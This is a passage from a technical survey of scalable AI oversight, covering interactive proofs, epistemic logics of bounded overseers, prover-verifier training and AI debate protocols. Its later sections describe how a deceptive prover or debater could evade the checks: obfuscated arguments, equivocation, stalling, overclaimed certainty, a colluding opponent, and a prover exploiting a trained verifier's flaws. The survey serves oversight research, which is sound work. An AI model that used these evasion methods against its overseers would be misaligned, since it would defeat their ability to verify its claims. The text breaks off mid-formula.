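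The last group describes the protocol. The term fₜⁿ stands for the verifier's view of a run in which the prover has evidence t, and n measures how complex the run is, for instance how hard the challenge was. The verifier does not get to see t itself. There are five axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if a run of complexity m gives an agent a reason for α, so does a run of any higher complexity n.
- **Completeness:** t:ₚα ⇒ Pr(fₜⁿ:ᵥKₚα) ≥ 1 − 1/nᵏ. If t is the prover's reason for α, the run very probably gives the verifier a reason to accept that the prover knows α.
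- **Soundness:** ¬(t:ₚα) ⇒ Pr(fₜⁿ:ᵥKₚα) ≤ 1/nᵏ. If t is not the prover's reason for α, the run very probably gives the verifier no such reason.
- **Completeness in the limit:** if t is the prover's reason for α, then in a run of infinite complexity the probability is approximately 1.
- **Soundness in the limit:** if t is not the prover's reason for α, then in a run of infinite complexity the probability is approximately 0.

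With k = 2 and n = 100, the completeness axiom gives a probability of at least 99.99%. Completeness and soundness hold only once n passes some threshold m, which can depend on k. The logic cannot express "for every k there is an m", so the modeller supplies a set of statements for each pair of m and k. The two limit axioms apply to statements that have a threshold for every k. The logic therefore cannot establish that a given protocol works, so the modeller has to know this already and build it in.

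An overseer in this logic is still logically omniscient, because the first axiom in the table is closure under implication and another rule says that each agent knows every theorem. The protocol adds reasons but doesn't remove this omniscience. *Logic of Non-Monotonic Interactive Proofs* (2012) explicitly calls the agents in a related system "resource-unbounded".

The axioms cause a second problem for anyone who wants to model lies. Lehnherr and colleagues introduce the logic by noting that a dishonest prover has a small chance of convincing the verifier of something false. But in this logic, a run never gives the verifier a reason to accept a falsehood. Suppose a run gives the verifier a reason for "the prover knows α". Anything an agent has a reason for is true, so the prover does know α. Whatever an agent knows is also true, so α is true. To describe an overseer who accepts the false result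 d after an unlucky run, a modeller would have to drop the truth axiom for the verifier's reasons, so that those reasons support belief instead of knowledge.

### Knowledge within a time limit

In *Knowledge and Security*, Pucella (2013) explains why logics of this kind struggle with cryptography. Possible worlds are good at separating what can happen from what cannot, but cryptography depends on how hard things are to do. Pucella judged that logics of resource-bounded knowledge were still too immature to handle this.

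Halpern, Moses and Tuttle's *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (1988) had already introduced a notion of practical knowledge for agents with limited computing power and used it to define interactive proofs. Its verifier knows only what it can work out efficiently, whereas the verifier of Lehnherr and colleagues immediately knows every consequence of what it knows.

*Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) develops a similar idea in detail. It defines knowledge relative to a polynomial-time program M, which takes everything the agent has seen and returns either a correct answer or "?". An agent knows a fact relative to M if M returns "true" for it. M is close to a sound knowledge algorithm with a time limit, and knowing a fact relative to M likewise implies knowing it implicitly.

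The main example concerns square roots of remainders. Dividing 100² by 1591 leaves a remainder of 454, so 100 is a square root of 454 modulo 1591. Anyone given 454 and 1591 implicitly knows the square roots, because the two numbers determine them. But when the second number is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows an efficient way to find one. A prover may still have a square root, perhaps because it chose the root first and squared it.

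Fischer and Zuck use this case to criticise an earlier proposal by Moses, which required an efficient algorithm that always decides whether the agent knows a fact. No such algorithm is known for square roots in general, so under Moses's proposal the prover would not count as knowing the root it has stored. A program that may answer "?" can square the prover's stored number and check whether the result matches.

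Because a verifier can reach a wrong answer by chance, they also define belief relative to a program that sometimes makes mistakes. New information can lower an agent's confidence in such a belief, but it can never make the agent stop knowing something it already knew.

The verifier also does not know which strategy a cheating prover will use, and Fischer and Zuck consider it unrealistic to assign probabilities to the possible strategies. In their logic, the verifier knows or believes something only if it would under every strategy the prover might follow. The same caution makes sense for an overseer of an AI, because the overseer can calculate the odds of its own coin tosses but not the odds that the AI will cheat in a particular way.

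### Knowing a claim without having its proof

Suppose an AI claims that two anonymous friendship networks, G₀ and G₁, are really the same network with the members numbered differently. The obvious certificate is a key that matches the old numbers to the new ones. Wang sets out a protocol that convinces the verifier without revealing the key:

1. The prover renumbers G₁ at random and sends the result, H.
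2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
3. The prover sends a key that matches the chosen network to H.
4. The verifier checks the key.

If G₀ and G₁ are different networks, H cannot match both, so a liar fails each round at least half the time and passes 20 rounds at most about once in a million tries. If the claim is true, the verifier sees one random-looking key per round. It would need two keys for the same H to match G₀ to G₁, and it never gets both.

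A protocol like this is zero knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The formal test is whether the verifier could have produced the whole conversation alone. Here it could, by tossing the coin first, renumbering whichever network the coin picked, and writing the messages down in the usual order. An overseer who has questioned an AI in this way therefore cannot use the transcript to convince anyone else, because the overseer could have made it up.

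Halpern, Moses and Tuttle proved that a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no practical knowledge of any fact other than the one being proved. Wang explains a later theorem by Halpern, Pass and Raman that makes the connection exact. The theorem covers questions about the starting situation whose answers an efficient program can check. A protocol is zero knowledge exactly when, for every such question, any polynomial-time verifier that can produce an answer after the conversation could already have produced one beforehand with almost the same probability. The logic of Lehnherr and colleagues can express only a weaker condition, that the verifier very probably does not learn the prover's reason t.

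So the verifier knows that the two networks are the same but could not prove it to anyone. Artemov and Protopopescu (2016), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, build a logic around such cases. They start from intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it. They then read KA as "someone has verified that A has a proof". Three principles describe how K behaves:

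- A ⇒ KA holds. Anyone who has a proof of A can check it, and a checked proof is a verification.
- KA ⇒ A fails. There is no general way to turn a verification into a proof.
- KA ⇒ ¬¬A holds. If someone has verified A, then A cannot be false.

Zero-knowledge protocols are one of their examples of knowing without a proof. Another is Fermat's Last Theorem, which most mathematicians know is true because they trust experts, although they could not prove it themselves. A third is a person on the subway who finds their backpack cut and their wallet gone. They know somebody stole it, but a constructive proof would have to name the thief.

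Two of these principles do not suit a bounded overseer. The first requires that a proof can always be checked, but our overseer cannot finish checking a list of 1,024 steps. The third rules out error, but 20 rounds of questions leave a one-in-a-million chance of it. Artemov and Protopopescu accept a probabilistic check as knowledge if the chance of error is "cosmologically small", and an overseer can approach that level by adding rounds.

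### When the calculation asks people for answers

The classic protocols need the whole calculation in mathematical form so that they can turn it into polynomials. But many tasks people want AIs to do also depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where only a person can judge whether each passage is right. They treat the person as an oracle, a function that the prover and the verifier can both query but not inspect. The verifier should make far fewer queries than the full calculation does.

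Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can achieve this for every calculation. Our example shows why if applying f means asking an expert for a judgement. The AI reports 1,024 questions and answers, and the answer to question 700 is a lie. The expert could have answered that question in any number of ways, so the other 1,023 answers don't reveal the lie, but the final result depends on it. To be confident in the result, the overseer would have to ask the expert nearly all the questions again.

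Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough under either of two conditions.

The first is that the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A liar then has to falsify many answers to change the result, and random checks are good at finding widespread lies. If a result can withstand changes to a quarter of its 1,024 answers, a liar must falsify more than 256 of them. Ten random checks would then find at least one false answer about 94% of the time, and the odds would be the same with a million answers.

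The verifier must check the prover's questions as well as the answers. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the prover can use an ordinary doubly efficient proof to show that it chose them correctly. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The protocol then works backwards, level by level, and at each level the prover shows that its questions follow from the answers below. Before the checking starts, the prover must also send a checksum for each level, which is a short summary of the answers at that level. Without the checksums, it could wait to see which answers the verifier asked about and then change its other answers to fit.

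In the version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of levels. A chain of 1,024 judgements, each depending on the last, has 1,024 levels, so this version would save nothing. In another version by Chen and colleagues, the number of queries depends only on how robust the calculation is, but the protocol is sound only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument instead of a proof, and its security depends on assumptions about which problems are hard.

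Chen and colleagues argue that tasks involving human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn does not mean much. But some important tasks are not robust. If a single bad clause makes a contract unacceptable, one false answer is enough to change the verdict.

They suggest adding robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works against scattered human errors, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one question. If three people answer each of 1,024 questions, the prover can reverse one majority by falsifying two answers out of 3,072, or 0.07% of the total. With 101 people per question, it must falsify 51 out of 103,424, an even smaller share. Repetition alone therefore does not make a fragile calculation robust in the sense the theorem requires.

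The second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A false answer in one place then implies false values almost everywhere, so the verifier needs only a single query. This protocol is also an argument. It places no condition on the calculation, which can be as fragile as ours. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, so the method could cover calculations that look things up in a fixed copy of the web.

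It is harder to see how the result could cover a human expert, because the verifier has to query the polynomial at points that do not correspond to any real question. Someone with the whole database can calculate the polynomial's values there, but nobody has a table of everything the expert would say. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

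When neither condition holds, an alternative is to add a second AI that looks for the false answer, as in debate.

### Checking an AI without seeing its evidence

An AI may need to prove a claim that rests on confidential data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI that reads an employee's medical records and reports that the person is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check the report but should not see the records, and checking it takes a doctor's judgement. Another example is an AI that has designed a drug. A business partner wants evidence that the molecule works before paying for it, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret.

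Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can hide the evidence for every calculation that consults an oracle, even if the verifier may take longer than the calculation itself. This holds even if the protocol only has to keep the verifier from obtaining the full evidence or an equally good substitute, which is a much weaker requirement than zero knowledge.

The proof uses a large table of random results. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a 0 means the molecule passed. With m tests, the table has 2ᵐ rows. The AI claims that some molecule passes every test, and its secret is that molecule's identity. A verifier can look up a result only by naming the molecule and the test.

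Suppose a cheating prover picks a molecule at random and pretends the molecule passed everything. It runs the honest prover's program on these invented results, so it sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the results were real. The verifier can catch the lie only by looking up that molecule's real results, so it must know which molecule to look up. If the protocol is sound, the prover's messages must therefore let the verifier find the right row of the table. An honest prover's messages do the same, so the verifier learns the secret.

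Debate has this problem too. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the verifier. If only the honest debater knows it, a version of the same proof applies.

The AI can keep its evidence hidden if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The doctor would sign each judgement and the laboratory each test result. The AI could then prove that it holds correctly signed answers that support its claim, without revealing them. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every calculation that consults an oracle, with a single prover and a verifier that does little computation. They assume only that collision-resistant hash functions, a standard cryptographic tool, exist.

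Signatures also solve the problem of the lie at step 700, because the AI cannot forge the expert's signature on a false answer. The method requires neither a robust calculation nor a second AI, but the overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. The signer also sees every question, so the evidence is hidden from the overseer but not from the doctor or the laboratory.

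If the signer is human, the scheme saves less human work than it seems to, because the expert has to answer and sign all 1,024 questions even though the overseer does little. But under the robustness condition, an AI that can predict the expert's answers well could fill in most of them, and the expert would answer only the few that the overseer checks.

### Training a prover and a verifier

The theorems show that good protocols exist, but someone still has to build an AI that follows them. In a prover-verifier game, a limited but trusted verifier learns to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful, untrusted prover. Training typically rewards the verifier for reaching correct verdicts and the prover for convincing it. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists such games as a research priority and recommends Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) as an introduction. It raises questions about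 how best to train the prover, which problems allow provable guarantees, and whether those problems resemble the ones people will want AIs to solve.

The guarantees training can provide depend on whether the verifier is also trained. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models in 2024. These models learn to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier from a known interactive proof. Chen and colleagues explain that soundness is the same as in the classic theory, but completeness holds only on average over a range of inputs.

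Training can therefore affect how often the model manages to prove its true answers, but not how often the verifier accepts false ones. Suppose that a model proves 95% of its correct answers and that the verifier accepts a false answer at most once in a million tries. The overseer loses one correct answer in 20. If the model later meets unfamiliar questions, that loss may rise, but the limit on false answers stays the same, even if the model becomes much more capable or starts trying to deceive. (If the protocol is an argument, this lasts only as long as the model cannot solve the hard problems it relies on.)

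However, a self-proving model needs a task that already has an interactive proof. For many other tasks, such as judging whether an essay is honest, the verifier has to learn what to accept, and we have to measure its soundness by testing it. If a trained verifier rejects all of 1,000 false claims from one prover, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 0.3% of similar false claims from that prover. Unlike a soundness theorem, which covers every prover strategy, this test gives little evidence about a prover with a different strategy.

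Training can also teach the prover to exploit the verifier's flaws, because a prover rewarded for convincing the verifier will repeat any trick that works. If the verifier is fixed and has a proven error rate of one in a million, there is no trick to learn, because a false claim gets through only by luck. About ten false claims might succeed in ten million attempts, and doubling the number of rounds would reduce the error rate to about one in a trillion. But if the verifier is also trained, a false claim that succeeds may expose a flaw that the prover can exploit again.

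## Adding a second AI that disputes the claim

An overseer working alone who checks ten random steps out of 1,024 has about a 1% chance of finding the one wrong step. In a debate, a second AI, called the opponent, also looks for the error. It has roughly as much computing power as the prover, and it wins by showing the overseer that the prover is wrong.

### Halving the dispute

Suppose the prover claims that the calculation ends in d, and the opponent disputes this. Both accept the starting number x₀. Each round of the debate has two moves:

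1. The prover states the number in the middle of the disputed stretch.
2. The opponent picks the half in which it claims there is an error, and the debate continues with that half.

Ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one, which the overseer checks by applying f once. If the step is wrong, the opponent wins. Otherwise, the prover wins.

The table follows a debate about the list with an error at step 700, where every number from x₇₀₀ onwards is wrong.

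| Round | Disputed steps | Number the prover states | Correct? | Half the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | x₅₁₂ | Yes | Second |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | x₇₆₈ | No | First |
| 3 | 513 to 768 | x₆₄₀ | Yes | Second |
| 4 | 641 to 768 | x₇₀₄ | No | First |
| 5 | 641 to 704 | x₆₇₂ | Yes | Second |
| 6 | 673 to 704 | x₆₈₈ | Yes | Second |
| 7 | 689 to 704 | x₆₉₆ | Yes | Second |
| 8 | 697 to 704 | x₇₀₀ | No | First |
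| 9 | 697 to 700 | x₆₉₈ | Yes | Second |
| 10 | 699 to 700 | x₆₉₉ | Yes | Second |

Only step 700 is left. The overseer applies f to x₆₉₉, gets a different number from the prover's x₇₀₀, and rejects the claim.

A prover with a false result cannot avoid being caught by changing its numbers during the debate. The disputed stretch starts with a correct number and ends with a wrong one. If the prover states a correct number for the midpoint, the second half also starts correct and ends wrong, and if it states a wrong number, the first half does. An opponent that always picks that half will end up with a single step that goes from a correct number to a wrong one. If the prover's result is true, it can state correct numbers throughout, and the last step will pass whichever halves the opponent picks.

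A calculation of a billion steps would take 30 rounds, but the overseer would still apply f only once.

### Relying on the opponent

The opponent needs the correct numbers to pick the right half, so it has to do the calculation itself. One bad choice can lose the debate. If the opponent picked the first half in round 1, all the remaining steps would be correct and the overseer would accept the false result. An opponent that colluded with the prover could do this on purpose. But a bad opponent cannot make the overseer reject a true result as long as the prover plays correctly.

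Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes one of the two AIs is truthful, although oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI. Their protocol needs only one AI, which the verifier resets to an earlier state between questions, but it applies only to robust calculations.

The assumption also fails if the argument contains a flaw that the opponent cannot find.

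### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (*AI safety via debate*, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one AI's gain is the other's loss), so each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

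"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where a person should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The AIs follow one path through a large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every argument for and against each place. If both argue well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching them play and counting the final score.

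To find out how far this could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements s₁, s₂ and so on, and outputs "true" or "false". Longer debates let the same judge answer harder questions:

| Statements | The answer to q is yes exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One | some s₁ makes H(q, s₁) true | NP |
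| Two | some s₁ makes H(q, s₁, s₂) true for every reply s₂ | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | there is an s₁ such that for every s₂ there is an s₃, and so on, that makes H true | PSPACE |

The last row contains the proof. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the condition in that row, for a suitable H. The condition also means that the first debater can force a win, so if both debaters play perfectly, the first wins exactly when the answer is yes. The full winning strategy may be exponentially long, but the judge only has to run H once, on the statements the debaters actually made.

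Counting primes shows what the opponent adds to an ordinary certificate. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose the prover claims there are 173. It must say how many are in each half of the range, perhaps 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up. The judge checks that these add up to 173, and the opponent picks the second half, which contains only 75. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after ten rounds they reach a single number that the prover has miscounted, which the judge tests for primality. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 rounds, which a judge could manage. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and no real debater could count that many primes.

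Shamir's theorem already covers PSPACE with one prover. A second AI helps when the calculation asks people for answers, because Shamir's method then no longer works in general. Guan and colleagues note that the debate theorem still holds when the calculation can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. If the prover lies about an expert's answer to question 700, the opponent can point to that question and the overseer can ask the expert. This requires neither a robust calculation nor signed answers from the expert. Chiesa and colleagues explain that debate avoids the known limits on single-prover checking only because it assumes that one debater is honest.

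### How much the overseer has to read

In the halving debate, the overseer applies f once but also reads the numbers the prover states. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this reading in queries, each of which reads one bit (a 0 or 1) of the question or the debate transcript. Such a query takes much less work than an oracle query, which might require an expert to study a document for an hour. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must be able to read to always reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays perfectly.

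The basic protocol treats a calculation as a circuit of m gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total: log₂ m for the gate's number, two for its inputs, and one for its claimed output.

If f takes 1,024 gates, our whole calculation has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million. The overseer would only need to read about 23 bits and check one gate, rather than apply f.

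The same idea covers all of PSPACE. The debaters first hold a debate of the kind Irving and colleagues describe, which the judge does not read. The prover then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the opponent names a wrong gate. This calculation has only polynomially many gates because the judge runs in polynomial time, so the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

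Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the problems that debate can settle with this little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question. Across all its possible runs, a judge that reads a·log₂ n bits looks in fewer than nᵃ places, so the advice can supply a polynomial-size table describing everything the judge might do.

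A judge cannot do much better. If it reads ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where it might look, so when the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is a minimum. The number their protocol uses depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with n³ gates it would be about 63, which is still very little reading. They leave open how the number would change if the debaters had limited computing power or the judge had to consult people.

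### Debaters with limited computing power

A theorem about debate has little bearing on real AIs if the honest debater needs unlimited computing power. It might, for example, be able to win only by searching through every possible solution. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols that avoid this problem. For a calculation that takes T steps and uses predictable human answers, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, little more than the calculation itself, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of questions the overseer puts to people does not grow with T.

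The calculation can consult an oracle that stands for human judgement. The debaters predict what people would say instead of asking them, and they may lie about their predictions. During training, only the overseer asks real people questions, while the debaters can work through calculations of any length. After training, people answer no questions, and users trust the prover's output unless the opponent objects.

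The simplest protocol applies when people always give the same answer to the same question:

1. The prover writes out every step of the calculation.
2. The opponent names a step that it claims is wrong.
3. The overseer reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and checks it, asking a person if necessary.

In our example, the opponent names step 700 at once. This is faster than halving because the overseer doesn't read any midpoints. The prover must commit to its list before the opponent names a step, or it could alter the list in response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination. The method also lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. With a language model, creating such a copy can be as simple as deleting earlier messages from its input.

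Suppose one AI (the prover) drafts a long contract, and a lawyer can judge whether any one passage is sound. A second AI (the opponent) picks the worst passage, and the lawyer reads only that. This works only for reasoning that people could check in full given enough time. The prover can also propose a solution, such as a plan with a justification for each part, and defend it in the same way.

### When people give different answers

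People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a human answer as random. The overseer asks a randomly chosen person. In their example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. Perhaps three in four people would say that a particular study has such a flaw.

The final result of the calculation is then random too. The prover claims that it is "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. If that is false, the probability is at most 1/3, because the theorem does not cover cases in between. Each step of the calculation takes one round:

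1. **Estimate.** The prover states the probability that the next answer is "yes", given the answers so far. For the study, it should say 0.75.
2. **Shared randomness.** Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. **Answer.** If the combined number is no greater than the prover's estimate, they record "yes", and otherwise "no". Since 0.3 is less than 0.75, they record "yes".
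4. **Challenge.** The opponent can challenge the estimate, which ends the debate, or let it stand and go on to the next round.

After a challenge, the overseer asks many randomly chosen people the disputed question. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to the prover's estimate, the prover wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins. If nobody challenges, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

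The shared randomness prevents the prover from choosing whichever answer suits it. Without it, when three-quarters of people would say "yes", either answer is plausible, and no survey could show that the prover had picked "no" dishonestly. Each side chooses a number, and the combined number is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as at least one side chose at random, so a dishonest debater cannot influence it.

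An honest prover with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest prover with a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. The overseer can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. About 130 debates would make that verdict 99% reliable.

### Twenty million judgements

The main difficulty is that a prover could misstate each of 1,024 estimates by too little for anyone to notice, and the errors could add up. The protocol therefore needs the calculation to be stable, meaning that small errors in its intermediate answers change its final answer only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a Lipschitz constant, K. If the probability of answering "yes" to each intermediate question changes by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must change by less than K × δ.

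The average of a survey's answers is stable, with K around 1, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is very unstable, because changing one answer reverses it. If each of 1,024 answers had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the odd-or-even result would be wrong about 44% of the time.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and after a challenge the overseer collects

192 × d² × log 100

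answers. The logarithm is the natural one, since a step in the proof is an equality only with that base. For K = 1, d is 150, and the overseer needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers. A person who gave one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 166 years.

The number is so large because the overseer accepts the prover's estimate only if it differs from the survey result by less than 1/(4d), which is 1/600. An estimate of 75% would fail if the survey gave 75.2%.

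The same 19.9 million answers would settle a dispute about a calculation of a billion steps. But running our calculation directly would take at most 1,024 human answers, with at least a 2/3 probability of the right result. With these constants, debate saves human work only on calculations that would otherwise need more than about 20 million human answers. The number of answers debate needs also grows with the square of K, to about 2 billion for K = 10. If K were as large as the number of steps, as it can be for an unstable calculation, debate would always need more human answers than running the calculation.

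The debaters have more to do. In each round, an honest debater samples 192 × d² × log(100T) of its own predictions. In our calculation, that is about 50 million predictions per round, or 51 billion in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that the number of answers needed from the judge is constant, not trying to make it small. By direct calculation, about two million answers would give the final check the 2% error rate that the proof needs. Setting d to 15 would also keep the honest side ahead, since a prover with a true claim would win at least 57% of the time and one with a false claim at most 46%. Together these changes reduce the number to about 20,000, which is still far too many for a single judge.

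Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the theorem in Lean. Its constants differ from the paper's, and the researchers advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and measures time only in oracle queries.

### What the overseer knows after a debate

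The logicians' definitions of knowledge can describe what a debate achieves, although they were not proposed for this purpose. Let φ be the false claim that all 1,024 steps are correct. Before the debate, the overseer knows implicitly that φ is false (K¬φ) but has little chance of working this out. After the opponent points to step 700 and the overseer applies f once, the overseer knows explicitly that φ is false (X¬φ).

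In Soysal's model, an agent knows whatever it could quickly answer if asked, so the opponent helps by asking about step 700. The question could also help a judge who has enough time but fails to notice what matters.

The translation works less well for the debate's verdict. A wrong step proves that the prover's list is wrong, but the final result could still be correct. The prover might have made a second error that cancelled the first, or invented the steps. An overseer that rejects the result therefore assumes that a prover with a correct result would have defended it with correct steps.

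The gap is wider when the last step passes. The overseer then explicitly knows that one step is correct and has checked none of the other 1,023. It accepts the result because it assumes the opponent would have found any error. A knowledge algorithm that returned "Yes" to the result here would be sound only if the opponent never missed an error.

In the impossible-worlds model from earlier, the overseer starts out 50% sure that the list is correct, and ten random checks that find no error raise this to 50.2%. Suppose instead that the overseer checks one step named by an opponent, which finds an existing error 90% of the time and otherwise names a correct step. If the step passes, the overseer should be about 91% sure that the list is correct. If the opponent names steps at random, the overseer should be only 50.02% sure after the same result. The overseer makes a single check in both cases,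 so its confidence depends almost entirely on what it knows about the opponent.

Calculations that consult people do not fit the translation either. If step 700 is an expert's judgement, the overseer's information may be compatible with either answer, so the overseer does not know, even implicitly, that the prover's answer is false. Asking the expert gives the overseer new information, and the opponent's role is to identify which of the 1,024 questions is worth asking.

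Honest strategies win in the theorems, but training has to find them. Irving and colleagues note that real AIs will only approximate the best strategies, and that no theory guarantees they will then be honest. They also describe a possible training cycle in which both AIs learn to be honest and lose the ability to point out lies because there are none to point out. One AI then starts lying again and wins for a while.

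The number of possible statements is a further obstacle. A debater writing 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸⁰ statements to choose from. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) note that existing methods for learning repeated games take longer to run as the number of possible moves grows, which can make them unusable for debate. Their more efficient method uses an oracle, which represents an AI model, to keep the player's regret low. Regret is how much worse a player does than it would have done with the best fixed choice in hindsight. A debater with low regret can still miss the error at step 700 if none of its fixed choices would reliably have found it.

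## Allowing for debaters who cannot find every flaw

In the halving debate, the opponent wins because it can repeat the whole calculation and see where the prover's list goes wrong. But an AI may be able to tell that a conclusion is false without being able to find the step that makes it false.

### Debates between people about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

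Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them:

| Trick | New rule |
|---|---|
| Answering vaguely and steering away from weak points | Each debater states explicit claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Using an ambiguous word and later picking whichever meaning helps | The other side can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
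| Asking the same question again and again so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty to beat an honest 98% | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

Human debaters cannot be copied, so one version of the second rule used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

One tactic, the obfuscated argument, was not stopped by any of the new rules. The dishonest debater makes a long argument in which a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

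They give a method in formal logic for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both A and "A implies F". Together these claims imply F, so one of them must be false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which.

The debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. After two rounds of splitting there are four claims, and after ten there are 1,024, but still only one is false. To find it, the other debater would have to settle ten uncertain statements in a row.

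The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

### An error nobody can locate

Suppose that f in the 1,024-step calculation is now a simulation that takes a day to run. The overseer can run it ten times, and the AIs cannot run it at all during the debate. Both AIs have instead learned the same shortcut, which predicts the output of f almost perfectly. The prover fills in its list with the shortcut and gets step 700 wrong. The opponent uses the same shortcut and gets the same wrong number, so comparing predictions does not expose the error.

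Both AIs can still tell that the final result is wrong, because they have seen thousands of these calculations and none ended in a number like d. The overseer cannot check that kind of reason.

In the halving debate, the opponent now has to guess which half contains the error. It must guess right ten times in a row, which happens once in 1,024 debates. If the overseer instead lets the opponent name ten steps, the chance of finding the error is 10/1,024, the same as when the overseer picked ten steps at random.

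Now suppose the list is correct, but a dishonest opponent claims it contains an error. The overseer runs ten steps and all ten pass, which would also happen 99% of the time if the list were wrong. If the overseer accepts the list, it will also accept nearly every false one. If it rejects the list, a dishonest opponent can block any true result by claiming it contains an error.

Barnes and Christiano's mathematical example uses a 617-digit number, the same length as N. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but cannot always tell which of the two claims is false. A debater who always could would be able to find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range, and this is no more feasible here than it was for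 N. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this case to cause trouble, because the honest debater can explain to the judge why failing to find a factor does not show that the number is prime. They found no comparable explanation for the physics arguments.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge step by step can be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters can then examine only parts of it, and they may not know where to look for flaws.

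Debate therefore covers much less in theory. With unlimited debaters, it covered all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the overseer can trust only claims in MA. For these claims, the prover can write out a complete proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check with the help of random choices.

### What each party knows

The logicians' definitions of knowledge describe this failure well, although their authors did not apply them to debate. Let eᵢ be the statement that step i is wrong, and let X₀ mean that the opponent explicitly knows something. Then

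X₀(e₁ ∨ e₂ ∨ … ∨ e₁₀₂₄)

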